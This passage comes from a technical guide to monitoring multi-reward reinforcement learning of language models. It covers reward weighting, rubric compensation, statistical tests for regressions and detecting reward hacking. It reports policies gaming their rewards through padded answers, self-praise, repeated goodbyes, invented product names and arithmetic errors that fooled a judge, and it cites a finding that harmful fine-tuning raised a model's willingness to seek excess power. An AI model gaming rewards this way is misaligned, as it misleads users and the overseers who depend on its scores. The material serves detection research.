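$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-H_l/\tau}},$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings for rule $k$ and $\tau$ is 2 by default. Across ten safety rules, entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy at predicting human choices on one dataset. The weights raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. However, a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, even though it can't separate a good response from a bad one. Li and colleagues considered constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge. In GRPO, such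 a rule would have no influence on the update, whatever its weight.

### When one score is easier to raise

Giving two rewards equal influence within a group doesn't mean the model will do equally well on both goals over a whole run. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward was almost perfect after about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

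The average length reward stayed near its maximum throughout, so it gave no warning of the second fall. But the longest response in each batch grew sharply under GRPO at about the same time. When a score is nearly perfect on average, a team could therefore plot its extremes as well. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model trained with GRPO scored 23.1% and the one trained with GDPO scored 29.4%. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

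Reducing the weight of an easy reward may slow progress on it, but the policy can still have time to maximise it. Liu and colleagues tried smaller weights on the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

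Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. The new length reward was

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is correct and within 4,000 tokens,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now earns no reward, so the policy can't collect the length reward for a problem without solving it. Correctness fell only slightly at the start of training. On AIME, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% with the ordinary length reward to 57.7% with the conditional one, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect, since lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of long responses.

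A conditional score is harder to interpret. If 90% of responses are short but only half are correct, the conditional length score can't exceed 0.5, and it can fall when only correctness has gotten worse. The team should log the original length score beside the conditional one used in training. The same applies to Ye and colleagues' caption reward, which sets the language score to zero when a caption is too short or too long compared with a reference, and to Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness.

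*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. Four attempts at separate normalisation failed to beat a baseline with a single conditional reward. The logs are weak evidence against separate normalisation, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Another approach automatically reduces a score's weight as the score approaches its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by $(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$, where $s_k$ is the average score as a fraction of its possible range. With $\gamma = 1$, a format score averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight and a correctness score averaging 0.40 keeps 60%. On mathematics, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Reducing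 the weight of a score near its maximum is reasonable for format but risky for safety, where the last 5% may contain the most serious failures. The method also does nothing to prevent a score from falling after it has improved.

### Criteria that make up for one another

Even with each score's influence adjusted, the reward is still a sum, so a response can miss the most important requirement and make up the points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation and studies it in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most with more than 20 criteria, and used the weighted sum of a judge's verdicts as the reward.

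A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. It measured rubric coverage, the kind of score that training had optimised, with criteria written for each question. It measured appropriateness with criteria that physicians had written and the researchers had held out from training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

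One user in the benchmark wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The weighted sum rewards this behaviour. If $p_i$ is the probability that a response meets criterion $i$, and all the weights are positive, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward in proportion to $w_i/\sum_l w_l$, however difficult the criterion is. A reminder to drink fluids, which the model can already write, can therefore add as much to the reward as the right decision about emergency care, which the model can't reliably make.

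Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and reached 23.8 at step 300. The size of the drop also depended on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge that supplied the reward, but by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

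### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also showed that a team can find this weakness without training a policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to copy the behaviour of trained policies, and measured how the reward changed. This resembles the edit tests for individual scores, but it tests the total. The table below gives the average changes in points out of 100. The middle column shows results for the same criteria in groups where every criterion must be met, and the last shows results for ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method.

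| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording an answer changes every reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, mentioning an item raises the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by less than a point. An answer with both changes therefore gets a higher reward. Grouping removes the gain from mentioning an item, but deleting the most important advice still lowers the reward very little, even with ProRubric.

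### Groups of criteria that must hold together

ProRubric divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For something to avoid, complying means not doing it. Group $k$ passes only if every criterion in it holds:

$$P_k = \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i,$$

where $G_k$ is the set of criteria in the group, and $P_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The group's weight $W_k$ is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to groups that pass:

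$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k P_k}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose a rubric has four criteria: an urgent referral (weight 5), warning signs (2), possible causes (2) and home care (1). An answer that covers everything except the referral gets 5/10 from a weighted sum. If the referral and warning signs form one group and the other two criteria form another, the answer gets 3/10, because the warning signs add no points without the referral.

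If the criteria hold independently of one another, the value of improving one criterion is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j .$$

The product is the probability that all the other items in the group are satisfied. Satisfying an easy item therefore adds almost nothing to the score if the rest of the group fails, while satisfying the last missing item adds the group's full weight.

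ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group fail. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The first group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads each description and returns one verdict per group.

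To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on several variants of the reward, with three runs for each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
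| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost with the weighted sum. Shorter answers recover almost none. Tripling the weights of critical criteria, removing credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalising needless tests don't help either. The strong KL penalty preserves appropriateness mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, so coverage barely improves. The training questions do not seem to be the problem, since ordinary fine-tuning on example responses from the same collection raised appropriateness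 to 66.3.

Giving partial credit within a group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did asking the judge for one overall score, so the results don't show that all-or-nothing scoring is necessary. An overall score has no parts to plot. ProRubric gives a verdict for each group of criteria, but the log doesn't show which requirement caused a failure. A team that uses either reward can still have a judge check the original criteria one by one on a sample from each checkpoint. When only one group of criteria was used, about two thirds of the GRPO response groups received identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

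### What the controls leave unexplained

ProRubric recovers 10.8 points of appropriateness but still ends 17.3 points below the untrained model, partly because it adds the group scores, so extra material can still make up for a failed group. Its responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The controls do not show how much of the remaining loss comes from compensation between groups.

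The explanation also fits some subjects better than others. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria for appropriateness. With a weighted sum, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. They could not explain the improvement in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, so rewriting the criteria in groups seems to matter there as well. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 for the others. With only four subjects, the researchers could not separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

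Judges also disagreed about which answers were better. When they compared science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored the trained policy's science answers as less appropriate, and almost none of the trained answers it preferred passed its redundancy criterion. In its overall preference, completeness made up for repetition, much as it can in a weighted sum. In medicine, the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model. No clinicians rated the trained models' answers, although in a separate test DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' ratings almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65).

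Rubrics that omit important failures could also cause the reversal, and Mahmoud and colleagues blame them for a similar one. The ProRubric researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly the 36.8 that ProRubric reached by grouping the original criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, so each change helped when the other was already in place. The researchers did not count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' held-out criteria.

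## Reading the curves for regressions and exploitation

During a run, the team has to decide which movements in the component scores matter. A safety score can fall because the policy has become less safe, because the judge or the prompts have changed, or by chance. The curve may look the same in each case, so the team needs other records to find the cause.

### What to log at each checkpoint

Training software records some of this by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source GRPO program, lists the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the weighted total reward, the minimum, mean and maximum response length, and the share of responses that hit the length limit. The program also logs how often all the responses to a prompt got the same reward, in which case the prompt provides no training signal. It logs the KL divergence from the starting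 model only if the KL penalty is on. The penalty is off by default, so teams that leave it off have to measure the divergence separately.

These figures vary with the mix of prompts in each training batch. For comparisons over time, the team should set aside a fixed set of prompts, generate responses to them from every checkpoint with the same settings, and score them with the same version of each judge. For each checkpoint it can then record:

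- the mean and spread of each attribute's scores, including the lowest scores;
- the same figures for each type of prompt, such as medical questions or coding tasks;
- the length of responses and the share that were too long to finish;
- the KL divergence from the starting model;
- full responses to a few dozen of the prompts, plus the highest-scoring responses from recent training batches.

Length is easy to measure and often changes early. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends measuring the length distribution before training starts, as a baseline. If the spread of lengths shrinks while the average stays the same, the policy may be settling on a single template.

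The settings used to generate responses can hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take more resources or power than a task needed. When it answered immediately, it declined to do so 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. When it reasoned first, the difference was 1.2 points, within the noise. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but if users can switch off a model's reasoning, the team needs curves for both modes.

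### Patterns with more than one explanation

The same pattern can come from progress, exploitation or a change in measurement.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise together | Responses are better; every score favours the same feature, such as length; a new judge version is more lenient | Compare responses of similar length; rescore old responses |
| One score rises while another falls | The attributes conflict; one has too little effective weight; the policy is exploiting the rising score | Compare spreads within groups; read responses with the largest changes |
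| A score stops rising | The policy has reached the top of the scale; the judge can't distinguish the remaining errors; most groups have identical scores | Have people rate a sample; check the share of groups with no spread |
| One score jumps | The policy has found a shortcut; it has learned a format that the scoring program can read; the judge or the prompts have changed | Rescore old responses; read high-scoring responses from both sides of the jump |
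| The average is flat but one type of prompt gets worse | The policy has lost a skill; training contained few such prompts; it is chance, since some type will always look worst | Test new prompts of that type |

Rescoring saved responses, as Sunkavalli did with fixed essays, is a quick way to detect a change in the judge. If the old responses keep their scores and the new ones score higher on the same prompts, the policy has changed, but the new responses aren't necessarily better.

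A flat curve can be misleading in two ways. A score near its maximum can stay level while something related gets worse, as happened with the length reward in the GDPO experiments. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a checkpoint passes a safety check on 90% of 300 prompts, 30 of which are medical. If the medical pass rate falls from 90% to 60% at the next checkpoint while the rate on the other 270 prompts rises from 90% to 93.3%, the overall pass rate stays at 90%.

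### How large a change has to be

If the 300 prompts are a random sample, the standard error of a pass rate of 0.90 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{300}} = 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. If the team tests another checkpoint on 300 different prompts, the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which makes it 2.4 points. Two equally safe checkpoints would then differ by up to 4.8 points about 95% of the time, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 would be weak evidence of a regression.

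Reusing the same prompts helps because a difficult prompt tends to be difficult for both checkpoints, and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. If a share $b$ of the prompts goes from fail to pass and a share $c$ goes from pass to fail, the standard error of the difference on $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose 12 of the 300 prompts go from pass to fail and 3 go from fail to pass. The pass rate falls from 0.90 to 0.87 with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the fall is 2.3 standard errors. If the two pass rates came from different sets of 300 prompts, the same fall would be only 1.2 standard errors. The advantage of using the same prompts nearly disappears when many results change in both directions. If 30 prompts get worse and 21 get better, the fall is still 3 points, but its standard error is 2.4 points.

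Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference on the safety check is about 1.7 points instead of 2.4. The rule comes from tests of correctness, so a team should calculate the error for its other attributes from its own data.

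Wang also separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises from the choice of questions. A curve based on fixed prompts fluctuates only with prediction noise, so it can be smooth and still show a change that wouldn't appear on another 300 prompts.

Generating several responses per prompt and averaging neighbouring checkpoints both reduce prediction noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on 500 software problems, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging checkpoints is better suited to slow trends than to sudden falls, because it spreads a sudden fall over several checkpoints.

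A team can check its noise estimate by testing one checkpoint twice. Kaplan did this with 40 model versions and found an apparently significant difference in two of them, the 5% expected by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead estimates noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints of a run. Unlike the difference between two tests of one checkpoint, that variation can include real changes in the policy.

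A team could also miss a real fall in the safety pass rate. A change has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. With a standard error of 1.7 points, that is a fall of nearly 5 points, and detecting a fall half that size takes four times as many prompts. Results for each type of prompt are noisier because they rest on fewer prompts. With only 30 medical prompts, a pass rate of 0.90 has a standard error of 5.5 points.

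Watching more curves also produces more false alarms. If a team tests 20 independent curves at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Testing each curve at the 0.25% level lowers this to about 5%, but a score then has to move by three standard errors to raise an alarm. For attributes such as safety, where missing a regression would do more harm, the team may prefer to keep the 5% level and repeat the test on new prompts after each alarm. Watching a single overall score would avoid the problem but could miss the regression. In Kaplan's preliminary test, the average over seven attributes did not move even though two of them had shifted.

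### Planting a bias to see when exploitation starts

Statistical tests can show that a score has changed, but not that the policy is exploiting it. To study exploitation with a known cause, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge checks for a feature that should earn nothing. The reward is

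$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions, with one bias in each run. This gave eight settings.

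They tracked two signals, the reward gap and shortcut prevalence. The reward gap is the average of $R - J_{\text{clean}}$, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. Shortcut prevalence is the share of the highest-scoring responses that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. The researchers smoothed both signals over five steps, then looked for the first step at which the gap reached one threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and prevalence reached another (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). They repeated this for all 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common step as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and reported the full range.

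| Dataset and bias | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy exploited the bias in these six settings, where the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, warm closings on VerInstruct and fixed structure on HealthBench, exploitation did not appear before training ended. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

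The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Exploitation generally began later where the ratio was lower, perhaps because training on the task itself reinforces habits that accompany good responses. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, so it started at a disadvantage. If this explanation is right, the earliest exploits will be hard to spot, because they start out as features of good responses. But the pattern rests on only six runs, and the run with the highest ratio had the third-earliest onset.

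In five settings, the shortcut spread quickly after exploitation began. It spread slowly with the fixed structure on VerInstruct, where prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Qwen3-4B produced this structure only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the policy probably needed time to learn it.

The onset steps of these biases can vary between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) repeated coding runs with the same training recipe and found that exploitation took over at different times. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts.

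In CHERRL, comparing the final policies only with the starting model would have missed some of the damage. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained on the clean judge scored 47.4. The self-praise policy fell to 36.1, but the policy that exploited particular words reached 44.4 and the one that exploited warm closings reached 43.2. Both improved slightly on the starting model but missed most of the gain from training on the clean judge.

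A real run has no clean score to subtract from the judge's score. Suppose a helpfulness score rises from 0.70 to 0.80. In CHERRL, the researchers could see whether the clean score had risen by 0.10, or had fallen by 0.10 while 40% of responses began to earn the 0.5 bonus. In a real run, both cases produce the same curve because the judge's score includes the bias. Separate scores for safety and correctness don't solve this, because each can contain its own bias. CHERRL's clean score also comes from a language model, although in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

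### Finding the onset from the log

The responses may still reveal the shortcut. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late responses and proposes a shortcut. It then counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps and searches more closely around the point where it starts to spread.

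In four of the six exploited runs, the best version's estimate fell within the onset range, and in the other two it was five and six steps too early. Estimates from a general coding agent using the same language model were a total of 198 steps from the reference onsets, compared with 120 for the best version. A simpler monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks suspicious only when it spreads across many responses in the log.

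The agent sometimes misidentified the shortcut. In the run with warm closings, for example, it blamed padding with comments about the response. A person needs to read the responses it cites before changing the reward. In an exploratory run with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, the final step, although the reference onset was step 116. Saving responses from intermediate checkpoints prevents this error only if the agent or the person reading the log looks at them.

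The agent worked on completed logs, so the test doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training. The researchers scored it only on runs with exploitation, so its false-alarm rate on runs without exploitation is unknown. Each run had one planted bias that left recognisable wording or structure in the text, but an exploit such as confidently stating false facts might leave no such trace.

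### User reactions as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how these problems look close to deployment. The Meta team trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, called a Love reaction. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights stayed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and only the weight for Love changed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

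| Love weight | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both Love-trained versions also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

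The reward model correctly predicted the direction of change, since real users did give more hearts, but hearts were a weak proxy for satisfaction. Measuring hearts live would therefore have confirmed the gain without exposing the exploit. A length curve would also have missed the exploit, because average length changed by no more than 2%. The researchers found it by reading responses and then counting how often one word appeared, much as the CHERRL agent does.

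The team probably wanted some of the change. Responses became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Results by type of use are especially helpful here, because warmth that suits a chat about a break-up may not suit a question about tax.

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16%, but only the difference between Bradley-Terry scores has a clear meaning. If every response's score fell by 0.25, the formula predicts that people would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The rise in unsafe responses is harder to interpret. In a test on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.4 points would be about one standard error. Even with a million live prompts, the 95% interval for the 9.7% increase in Love reactions runs from less than 1% to almost 19%, because only about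 one message in a thousand received one.

### Declines that are not exploitation

A run can go wrong without any exploitation. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies each change between checkpoints by whether the training reward and an outside judge's score rise or fall. The study used policies about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For 64 prompts, it compared each response with the response to the same prompt at the next evaluated checkpoint, which gave 1,920 comparisons.

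| Training reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | 99 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one changes | Only one changes | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

A separate label marks the 75 comparisons in which two outside judges' scores moved in opposite directions. These distinctions help identify the cause. When the reward and the judge's score fall together, the policy is getting worse even on the reward it is trained to increase, so unstable updates are a more likely cause than a loophole in the reward. When the reward falls and the judge's score rises, the reward model may be penalising good responses.

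One response is a good example of reward hacking. Asked about tax software, an earlier checkpoint named H&R Block and TurboTax, while a later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which the model appears to have made up. The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

The counts are much less convincing. If the reward and the judge's score moved up and down at random, each of the first four rows of the table would have about 112 comparisons. The actual counts are close enough to 112 that chance could explain the differences. Each judge scored each response only once, so a one-point fall may not mean that the response got worse. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of apparent reward-hacking cases dropped from 127 to 86.

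The same problem affects the study's main argument for looking at individual prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking but some individual prompts did. Averages can hide such cases, but with 64 noisy comparisons per checkpoint, a few prompts would appear to show reward hacking even if there were none. A model that predicted which responses would show reward hacking next did better than chance, but its strongest predictor was a high previous score from the judge, and responses with unusually high scores tend to score lower next time through chance alone.

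A team that wants to use these labels can first apply them to two sets of responses from the same checkpoint. Any "reward hacking" or "collapse" labels in that comparison must be noise, and their frequency gives a baseline for judging the counts between different checkpoints.

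## Using evaluators that the policy is not trained on

In a real run, the nearest substitute for CHERRL's clean score is a held-out evaluator, meaning a judge, reward model, set of criteria or human panel whose scores never enter the reward. Training doesn't directly push the policy to raise these scores, so a gain that appears in both the held-out and training scores is more credible than a gain in the training score alone.

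### Why training inflates the score it uses

Suppose a correctness head overrates responses as often as it underrates them. Its average score over a random sample of responses is then about right, but training doesn't keep the sample random. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, and a response can score that high because it is good or because the head overrates it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let the score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an independent error that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score $\hat x$ is

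$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. When the highest-scoring of 16 sampled responses is kept, its expected score is about 2.0 above average, but its expected quality is only about 1.6 above average. The head overrates the chosen response by about 0.4, even though it has no bias over all 16. Scoring that response again with the same head gives the same inflated score, so rescoring can't reveal the error.

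In this simple case quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the head's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers were better. The model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length stops helping.

### A proxy and a gold model

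Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the many points in training where Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

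The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

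Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They would still have needed the gold score to know where to stop.

Adding preference data increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about 25%.

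Gao and colleagues note that a gold reward model can't show the difference between its labels and what people want. School mathematics avoids this problem because the right answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on word problems, with a judge that saw each solution but not the reference answer. When Wang trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a three-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

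One accepted solution added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Every other step was right, so the error was easy to miss.

These runs don't show the early improvement that Gao and colleagues found. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge gained more than four percentage points in held-out accuracy, averaged over repeated runs. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the direct reward.

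Accuracy on the training problems did rise in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policies' responses becoming less random. The policies gave their most probable answer more often, but that answer was no more likely to be right. A team that scores only randomly sampled responses could mistake this for new ability, even with a perfect evaluator.

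### Credit that other judges refuse

Rubrics can show where a training judge and a held-out judge disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses to 300 test prompts. The training judge and the panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

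The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let $C_t$ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but didn't credit at the previous one. Let $B_t$ be the criteria in $C_t$ that all three panel judges reject. If criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, the exploitation rate is

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}.$$

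Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, and every panel judge rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of the criteria with weight 2. The rate is then (3 + 2)/12, or 42%. If even one panel judge had accepted the criterion with weight 3, the rate would have been 2/12, or 17%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
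| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the exploitation rate rose by almost the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the increase wasn't limited to small policies.

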